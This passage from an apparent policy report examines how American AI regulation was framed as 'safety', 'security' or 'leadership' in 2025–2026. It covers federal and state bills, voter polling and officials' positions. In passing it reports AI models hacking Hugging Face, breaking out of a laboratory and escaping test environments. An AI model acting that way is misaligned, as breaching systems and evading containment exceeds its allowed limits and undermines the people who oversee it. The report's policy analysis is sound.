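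Obernolte and Trahan had first tried a larger package, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The 269-page discussion draft, dated the day Trump signed his testing order, covered jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat.

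Accounts of the draft's effect on state laws conflict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override several recent state measures, including Illinois's frontier bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, describes a three-year override of laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The Forum's account is more specific, and Illinois's bill seems to fit its description. A legislator deciding how to vote would have to resolve the conflict from the draft's definitions, because its patriotic title doesn't show which state laws it would override.

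Both parties also use the word "leadership." LegiScan's record of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill from April, lists four Democratic sponsors and one Republican.

### The state laws that passed

New York's RAISE Act is short for the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves "safety" out of its title but requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". The trade publication The Paypers describes both acts and Illinois's similar SB 315 in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

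| Law | Main duties | Penalties and checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing risk, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million a violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
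| Illinois, SB 315 | Greater transparency and accountability for the largest models | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

California, a Democratic state, sets its legal threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Obernolte, a Republican congressman, later used the same figures as the central threshold in his bill. The states also define the problem more broadly than CAISI's mission does, since California counts evading human control among the dangers.

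Romney's bill would have let an official forbid a release in advance. The California and New York laws are weaker in this important respect, because they mostly require companies to publish their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline might alert officials quickly to an escaped model, but they would not have tested it beforehand.

### Did the wording decide which bills passed?

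Security or leadership language has not been enough to get a bill through Congress. Members have tried "dominance", "leadership", "security", "risk" and an acronym for "frontier", and none of those bills has become law. Avoiding the word "safety" did not decide the outcome in the states either, since New York passed a law with the word in its title and California passed one without it.

That comparison has limits, because few bills of any kind get through Congress and the federal proposals would do different things. Romney's bill had almost no chance under any name, because the Congress in which he introduced it ended about two weeks later, when he also left the Senate. The entry in AIP's science-policy tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

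Party control fits the outcomes better than wording does. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers of the legislature in California, New York and Illinois, while Republicans control Congress and the White House. But a sponsor's party having a majority isn't enough to pass a bill. Hawley belongs to the Senate's majority party, and a year after introducing his bill he was still asking for a vote on it, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

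California is a better test because the same party stayed in power. In 2024 its Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and its Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. He signed SB 53 a year later, on the day Hawley introduced his bill. The new title referred to transparency instead of safety and security, but the contents had changed too. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely and exposed them to lawsuits over severe harms, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The new title may have helped, but a company would have cared far more about the removal of that liability.

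A frontier AI law from a Republican-led state would better distinguish between the two explanations. Texas and Utah have passed AI laws, but the account of the White House outline describes them as concerned with consumer transparency and data privacy. These laws show that Republican legislators will regulate AI in some circumstances, but not whether they would accept testing or incident reports for frontier models, or which word would persuade them.

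Accounts of the Senate talks also suggest that the obstacle was the content. According to Stan, the senators were still arguing over who would run the tests and how much power the government should hold. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts. A different title would not settle these disagreements. Basu pointed out that even a narrow bill would have to survive Trump's veto, and a president who thinks rules slow down American companies can object to them whatever they are called.

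There is weaker evidence that the wording helps bills attract sponsors, though a bill with sponsors is still far from becoming law. Romney found another Republican to sign a bill that would have created a licensing regulator, and three House Republicans backed a bill on emergency powers over AI companies. Nobody knows whether they would have supported the same bills under the name "AI Safety Act", and Obernolte had already worked on the subject for years.

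In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said their committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed by 3 January will lapse.

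## How voters respond to the different words

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI rules many times since Vance's speech, but most of these polls can't show whether "leadership" in a bill's title appeals to voters more than "safety", because the pollsters gave every respondent the same wording. Campaigners still quote the results as evidence that one wording works better than another.

### How to measure the effect of a word

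Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 voters whether AI companies should have to let outsiders test their models, and 70% agree. The rule is popular under that description, but the poll doesn't show whether it would be more popular as "safety testing" or "security testing". To find out, the pollster needs to assign voters at random to two groups, ask both the same question with only that word changed, and compare the answers. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, so if the gap is too big to be chance, the word caused it.

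Chance alone can produce a fairly large gap in support between two wordings. When support is near 50% and *n* people see each wording, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). With 1,000 people per wording, the margin is 4.4 points, so if 50% support "safety testing" and 54% support "security testing", the two words may well have the same effect. With 350 Republicans per wording, the margin is 7.4 points, and a survey would usually miss a real five-point effect among them. Telling whether a word moves Republicans more than Democrats is harder still, because the margin on that comparison is 10.5 points with 350 people from each party seeing each wording.

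Real surveys have somewhat larger margins of error than simple random samples of the same size, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives a margin of 4.2 points, about a third more than the 3.1 points for a simple random sample of that size.

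The alternative offered in a survey question can matter more than the label. In the same survey, 57% wanted to ban new data centres in their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative included guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, although the wording of the ban had not changed. A pollster who changes both the label and the alternative therefore can't tell which change affected people's answers.

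### Safety against speed

When polls ask people to choose between faster AI development and safety or public protection, far more choose safety or protection. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if development slowed, while 9% wanted speed even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American technological competitiveness, so it had no obvious interest in this result. But because the question combined safety and data security in one phrase, their effects can't be separated.

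Fox News avoided both words in its poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026. It found that 80% would put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

An AI Policy Institute poll offered nearly the same choice that Vance had in Paris, between a focus on "AI opportunity" and a focus on "AI safety review". *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 62% of Republicans chose safety review and 23% chose opportunity. The poll's description of safety review listed cyberattacks, biological weapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Most Republicans polled therefore accepted the word "safety" when it stood for the hazards that CAISI's mission emphasised, but the poll didn't test how they would react to it as a name for work on bias.

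Two university surveys asked about regulation without asking people to weigh it against speed. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports a nationally representative poll from April 2025 on whether government should regulate AI strictly. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults, between 16 June and 19 July 2026, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Annenberg draws its panel by random sampling, which makes its survey more trustworthy than surveys of people who volunteer online.

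| Source and date | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data-security rules, even if slower | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Regulate AI strictly | 58% | 66% | Not reported | 54% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (campaign group) | Focus on safety review, not opportunity | 69% | 74% | 70% | 62% |
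| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |

Democrats are 6 to 22 points ahead in every row, but majorities of both parties give the same answer each time. The party gap is older than the new vocabulary. In surveys of American local officials in 2022 and 2023, Democrats generally supported AI policies more than Republicans did, including rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". The gap varies, though. Eichen and colleagues found that party made no significant difference once they accounted for age, education, ideology and other traits. In a Vanderbilt University poll from March 2026, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

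The share of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little rose from 53% in the spring to 58% in the summer. The rise may be due to chance. The summer interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.

High support also doesn't mean that people will base their votes on the issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Better wording might raise a rule's approval by a few points without making anyone care more about it.

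### What voters do with "beat China"

The usual argument against AI rules is that they would let China win. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might cede its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them. In March 2025 the firm had asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive, and majorities in all three groups wanted the rules.

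The China argument does have some effect. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling effort, found in 2024 that two thirds of Americans, and the same share of Republicans, preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. It concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority view. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, found a similar result for the argument that rules harm innovation. Respondents were receptive to that argument, but bipartisan majorities still supported all five domestic proposals they considered.

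Voters still like the idea of American leadership. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But they also want rules, and most give up some of the lead when asked to choose between the two.

Leadership wording can also favour control, depending on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between giving developers freedom to innovate and keeping powerful AI from America's enemies while "maintaining America's strategic advantage". Voters chose the second option by 71% to 17%, with support from 77% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans and 63% of independents. The result can't be attributed to the leadership phrase alone, because the same option mentioned enemies.

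The strongest hint that leadership language helps with Republicans comes from polling on international agreements. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI instead of coordinating with other countries. A week earlier, the polling firm Morning Consult had surveyed 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In that survey, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported a negotiation described as President Trump forcing China "to agree to American rules" and making sure that "America, not China, sets the global standard".

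The description may have made a kind of treaty that many Republicans distrust sound like a victory they would enjoy. But the two questions also differ in the policy, the countries involved and the mention of Trump, and the campaign's question included no opposing argument. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, the sponsor's own announcement, presented the results as showing that voters agreed with Trump about safeguards. Loyalty to Trump could explain much of the 77%.

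GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older randomised experiment that came closer to isolating this kind of message. Researchers told respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave random groups different short news articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, and another warned that the race could raise the risk of catastrophe. The same design could measure how voters respond to "leadership" as a reason for testing models, but the original experiment was about the race itself and took place years before the 2025 rewording.

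### The seven-country experiment

The best randomised study of the new period is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults, 2,012 of them in the United States and the rest in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features a computer combines at random.

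The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. After reading a short account of the benefits and risks, each respondent chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature influenced the choice.

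Proposals aimed at safety won roughly 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time. The gaps for government over company rules and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

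The pooled preference for international rules came from five of the seven countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest of the seven.

Respondents' positions on the left-right scale made no difference to their choices, which is good evidence against the idea that the word "safety" itself repels people on the right. It isn't conclusive for American politics, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and someone can hold right-wing economic views without identifying as a Republican. They also asked about workplaces, police forces and armies, not tests of frontier models.

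Lundgren and Tallberg's randomised experiment tested a choice between safety and innovation, which are different aims for a law. It didn't measure the effect of relabelling, where an advocate describes the same law but replaces "safety testing" with "security testing". The choice they tested is therefore close to the one Vance posed in Paris, but not to the one Britain's ministers made when they renamed their institute.

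### "Safety testing" and "security testing"

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown random groups of Americans the same AI policy, changing only whether it was described as safety, as security or as a way to beat China. Two campaign polls contain questions that look like substitutes for such an experiment, but their results point in opposite directions.

Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's poll seem to prefer "safety" to "security". Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, and federal national-security testing had 59%. Support for the security version was lower among Republicans (65%, compared with 72% for safety testing), Democrats (56%, compared with 72%) and independents (56%, compared with 69%). On this evidence, an advocate who switches from safety to security loses support in every group, with the smallest loss among Republicans.

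The question wording undermines that reading. The "safety" version described a bill before Congress to make companies test their own systems, including for whether "bad actors" could weaponise them. The "national security" version described government experts already testing models by arrangement with companies. It ended by asking whether people supported "government safety testing", so the pollster called the subject safety testing in both versions. The institute says it used split samples for some subjects, but its published results list no separate group sizes for these two questions.

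Democrats had another reason to hesitate at the second version. In the same poll, 94% of them disapproved of Trump's performance as president, and his administration would employ the government experts. A Democrat might therefore want AI tested, but not by those experts.

Among Republicans, the Morning Consult poll points the other way. In that poll, 71% said the law should require "independent security testing" of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted no testing standards. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between a required "government safety review" and a voluntary one, 62% of Republicans chose the required review and 24% the voluntary one. The nine-point difference in support for a requirement may have less to do with the words "security" and "safety" than with who does the testing, since one question specified independent testers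 and the other the government.

Even two questions about national security testing can produce quite different results. Morning Consult told Republicans that President Trump was considering a plan for the government to test AI systems for national security risks, and 76% supported it. A month later, 65% of Republicans supported the AI Policy Institute's version, which did not mention Trump and included critics' argument that testing would slow American AI. This 11-point gap between questions with the same label is larger than either of the apparent effects that changing the label had on Republican support.

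Republicans in the Morning Consult sample showed no aversion to "safe". By 71% to 12%, they preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to make sure "that things stay safe" to David Sacks's statement that the private sector should be left to "cook". This is weak evidence about the word, because Sacks's slogan is easy to beat. Another question in the poll doesn't show how many Republicans want compulsory approval, because it offered only two forms of government review or "neither", with no option for voluntary tests.

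Republicans support security measures more than Democrats do when the measures concern foreign enemies. In the June poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats wanted controls on exporting AI to adversary nations. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports a separate AI Policy Institute survey of 1,023 likely voters that month, in which 72% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 61% of independents backed a bill to give Congress more oversight of chip exports. Republicans' greater support is for the policy itself, so an advocate can't obtain it for model testing merely by calling it security.

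Republicans were nine points ahead of Democrats on national-security testing, but that gap may be sampling error. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats, so the margin of error on the gap is about seven points before weighting and nearly ten after it.

### Reliability and the choice of examples

Hardly anyone has tested "reliability" on voters. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) comes closest, with a March 2024 survey that asked people how important certain qualities were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 1,756 Americans gave "accuracy and reliability" an average of 6.02, safety 5.65 and the reduction of bias 5.54. The 1,800 Germans rated safety slightly above accuracy and reliability, at 5.29 against 5.14.

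The American figures help advocates who argue from reliability, but they describe customers choosing a product, and a customer may value accuracy most without wanting a law about it. The survey used "reliability" to mean correct answers and "safety" to mean blocking illegal, dangerous or harmful content. Bias scored close to safety, even though officials in London and Washington quickly dropped the topic. Democrats rated all four qualities higher than other respondents did, so the average may hide more resistance among Republicans.

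The subject of a message may matter more than its label. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. It suggests this is partly because people are reluctant to think about death and find it hard to connect extinction to their own lives.

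In July and August 2026, after an AI system had broken out of a company's laboratory, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show approval or disapproval as they hear a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one case for "safety guardrails" worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present troubles such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, and only then came to catastrophe. The finding is useful for planning campaigns, including those aimed at conservatives, but focus groups are small, and no comparison group heard the same story told as national security.

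### What the data support for each party

In the polling, most Republicans accept AI safety rules under that name, at least when the rules concern weapons, hacking or loss of control. In the June poll, 83% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control, though neither question mentioned China or an enemy. Whether "security" or "leadership" would win noticeably more Republicans remains untested. The China negotiation question is the best reason to think "leadership" might, for that policy.

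Democrats show no sign of needing different words. Their support for national-security testing was 16 points lower than for safety testing, and if even a third of that gap came from the wording, security language would lose advocates some of their most reliable supporters. The findings for independents are the least certain, because Annenberg's summer sample included only 157 of them, which gives a margin of error of about eight points on a single figure even before weighting.

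An experiment could settle most of this. It would describe one rule, such as six weeks of outside testing before release, in four ways: as safety, security, reliability or leadership. To compare any two versions among Republicans with a margin of error of five points, about 770 Republicans would have to see each version, or about 3,100 in all. Since Republicans are about a third of voters, the whole survey would need roughly 9,000 people, or about 15,000 if weighting inflated the error as much as it did in Annenberg's survey. A conjoint design would cost less because each person judges several proposals. Either would cost a small fraction of the $15 million that Public First set aside for persuading conservatives.

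## How Republican and Democratic officials responded

Most voters in both parties tell pollsters that they want rules for AI, but by September 2026 officials within each party disagreed about the issue. Republicans ranged from a president who called warnings about AI a hoax to a Senate candidate who wanted development to slow down. Some Democrats presented rules as a way to protect American economic leadership, while others wanted prison sentences for people who built superintelligence.

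### The White House and its allies

By then Trump was rejecting the danger itself, which was a bigger obstacle than any dislike of the word "safety". After blaming the new warnings on "negative forces", he wrote on Truth Social that a "High IQ" president was all the country needed to manage AI, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). He also called himself a "Hoax Buster", according to Walker's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* (2026). Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, expected this stance to bring him into conflict with both the industry's leaders and Congress. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, pointed out that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

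Saying "security" instead of "safety" may win over a listener who fears hackers and dislikes the word "safety." Trump had been that kind of listener in June, when he signed the testing order. But the new wording won't persuade a listener who thinks somebody invented the danger.

David Sacks argued that worried companies could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same, as Basu reported. This is a fair test of sincerity, since a company that believes its product might kill everyone has reason to stop even if the law doesn't require it. The argument is weaker as policy, because if one company stops, the others can keep building the same systems, and the most worried company loses its influence over them. It is stronger for precautions that barely weaken a company's competitive position, such as letting outside investigators publish what they find,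 which Hawley had just accused OpenAI of failing to do.

Speaker Mike Johnson took a softer line, rejecting an emergency moratorium but saying on NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution". He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major laboratories to meet as soon as possible and agree on a common approach to safety. Two days later he defended Trump's use of the word "hoax", saying that Trump meant only the claim that everybody would be dead in ten years, and that the media had got excited 49 days before an election. On Johnson's reading, a Republican could worry about cyberattacks without contradicting the president. The House passed a bill that week on how data centres affect electricity costs, then adjourned until after the election. Trump did have technology leaders to lunch on 29 September, hours before he renamed AI.

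### Republicans who took the danger seriously

Some Republicans had become uneasy long before September 2026, though they seldom described their worry as "AI safety". In June 2025 a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation was making even people on the right nervous about what might go wrong, according to Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*. That November, as the White House considered an order to withhold federal money from states that passed AI laws, Fortune (2025) quoted two Republican governors who opposed federal attempts to override those laws. Ron DeSantis of Florida called slipping such a measure into the defence bill "an insult to voters", and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked Washington to "protect our kids and communities".

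Both governors spoke of children, local people and states' right to govern themselves, not of security, reliability or leadership. The first two subjects are close to those that did best in message tests. But protecting children did not unite the party either. In March 2026, after a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, Representative Kat Cammack of Florida said the ruling was not "the bombshell that everyone thinks that it is". Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) contrasted her reaction with Hawley's.

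Other Republicans spoke of AI in terms of security. Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, attended a demonstration of AI tools and said most of them were easy to get, which "increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. In August Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill to regulate AI. *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (Deseret News, 2026) placed the bill in a debate over whether the government or AI holds ultimate power. On 24 September Senator Todd Young of Indiana wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, warning that attackers using AI could strike hospitals and electric grids and asking for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026).

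Young's warning is purely a security argument, because it covers only deliberate attacks. It led to a small request for talks that would teach officials about the threats but would not require any company to act.

In the week after Trump's remarks, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story's account of the report quotes Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota calling the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was real and that anyone telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers should not be "cavalier" about them.

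Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana called loss of control "the Terminator risk", meaning that AI systems might turn into "an independent species" and "no longer work for us". Advocates had spent more than a year looking for military and intelligence comparisons because officials dismissed loss of control as science fiction, but Kennedy used a science fiction film to explain it. He also criticized the AI executives who issued such warnings. In a television interview reported in the Washington Examiner's *John Kennedy knocks AI executives’ messaging failures*, he blamed them for the backlash against their industry and called them "high-IQ, stupid people" and "terrible marketers".

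The dozen or so lawmakers are about a twentieth of the Republicans in Congress, and reporters usually hear from members who are willing to talk. Telling a reporter that a risk is real also doesn't commit a lawmaker to supporting a bill. According to MS NOW, most of these lawmakers agreed that Trump's position should not be the party's but struggled to say what the party's position should be. Cramer's remark was also about popularity, so fear of voters may explain some of the break with Trump.

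Tillis cited what the companies had seen as his reason. Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, credited the warning from Anthropic's chief executive when he called for a slowdown so that government could catch up. Neither man mentioned China in these remarks. Conservative commentators were also divided. *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*, from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, found that some called AI an "existential threat" to civilisation while others championed its growth.

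### Democrats

Democrats were more comfortable than Republicans using the word "safety", but they were no closer to agreeing on a policy. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a meeting for 15 September to debate what to do, and Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. According to Basu, Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but disagreed about whether to "shut it all down".

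Several Democrats had adopted the administration's vocabulary, and some used it against the administration. In a letter also signed by Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and others, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York demanded a "transparent, durable, and standardized" framework. According to her office, she complained that Trump's "constantly changing dictates" failed to address security risks, threatened American innovation and pushed the world towards Chinese alternatives. She accepted American leadership as the goal and argued that clear rules would serve it better than improvised decisions. Her argument reverses the usual claim that regulation helps China. It fits the events of summer 2026 quite well, since officials had forced one American company to cut off its foreign users and asked another to delay a launch.

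On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face reported the break-in, Rep. Ted Lieu said that Congress should balance "guardrails" against innovation in the race with China. He also said he could not name a single law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

Democrats had not borrowed all of this language from Trump. Before Mitt Romney left the Senate, he, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and two other senators proposed federal oversight of frontier models, limited to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, Romney spoke of risks "to national security and our humanity at large".

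Research and civil liberties groups objected most clearly to dropping bias and civil rights. Elected Democrats who cared about a wider range of harms tended to add to the list of hazards without challenging the word "security". At the House roundtable in April 2026, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy demand and its effects on the climate, according to the Office of Rep. Min. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October under the heading "Safe and Secure Frontier AI". They were meant to address "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasized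 the role of federal testers.

Hawley, a Republican, made one of the plainest appeals to rights when he introduced his testing bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. He said that Congress must not let "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take a back seat to AI, FedScoop reported. But civil liberties differ somewhat from the 2023 agenda's concern with bias. They protect people from surveillance and censorship, and may not help a woman whose job application an AI system has marked down.

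Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went furthest, seeking to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The bill Sanders unveiled on 23 September would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Other Democrats sought more conventional measures. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan committee with subpoena power, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews.

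In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. On 18 November 2026 he recommended in Washington that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) called a kill switch. His plan would also require independent testing through training, development and deployment, and let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments. The 2024 bill already had both "safe" and "secure" in its title, so better wording does not explain the change in his position. Recommending a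 power may also be easier than signing it into law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

### Which words went with which requests

| Official | Main terms | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Hoax, winning | Leave AI as it is |
| Johnson (R) | Safety, but not doomsday | A summit |
| Young (R) | National security, hospitals, grids | Talks with developers |
| Rogers (R) | Slowing down | Time for government to catch up |
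| Hawley (R) | Security, civil liberties, labour, existential risk | Compulsory classified tests |
| Gillibrand (D) | Security, economic leadership | One durable set of rules |
| Cantwell (D) | Safe and secure | Federal testing, and action on other harms |
| Newsom (D) | Safety | Testing, emergency shutdown, a cap on self-improvement |
| Sanders (I) and Casar (D) | Superintelligence | A ban and a pause |

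Officials who spoke only of security or leadership asked for weaker measures than those who spoke of existential risk, but the vocabulary probably didn't cause the difference. Romney had cited national security when he argued for an office that could block the release of an AI model. More likely, officials who feared greater harm wanted stronger measures and chose their words accordingly.

Hawley and Newsom also both expressed distrust of the companies, a theme mostly absent from the advocates' four arguments of 2025. Hawley attacked Big Tech, and Newsom accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". A senator who distrusts Silicon Valley can support outside testing without accepting any theory about AI, and the argument works in both parties.

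### The return of "safety"

In September 2026 politicians and reporters went back to saying "AI safety", despite earlier advice against the term. On 10 September Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Republicans and Democrats had already used the word "safety" together in July, when Ogles and Ramirez questioned OpenAI about the breach.

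Advocates changed most visibly. In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) framed its requests to the White House around Trump's own goals. On 16 September 2026 ARI (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They used the word "safety" seven times and "national security" once, and did not mention China. They called the risks "catastrophic and plausibly existential" and asked for independent checks on models before companies deploy them, even internally, which Trump's June order had not required. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

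Later that autumn Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote jointly to two White House officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes their subject as "AI safety" and the growing threat of cyberattacks. Cantwell's staff published that description, so the phrase may be more hers than Rounds's. One recipient, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, whose staff are not supposed to use the term "AI" in writing.

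Advocates could use the word "safety" again because the incidents and the resignation had changed what people associated with it. In Vance's speech it had suggested timid regulators and arguments about offensive content. After the summer of 2026 it suggested a model breaking out of a laboratory. Its meaning had also narrowed since 2023, when it covered bias and discrimination. The September letter mentions catastrophe, children and whistleblowers, but neither of those.

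Avoiding the word "safety" was reasonable advice for someone seeking a meeting with the Commerce Department in spring 2025, but it would have been poor advice for someone writing to the Senate in September 2026. ARI used both vocabularies within 18 months and suffered no obvious harm from switching, so the choice seems easier to reverse than its critics feared. But by early December the new freedom to say "safety" had not led to a federal law, and Senate talks had stalled over the bill's content.

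### The suspicion that safety rules protect large firms

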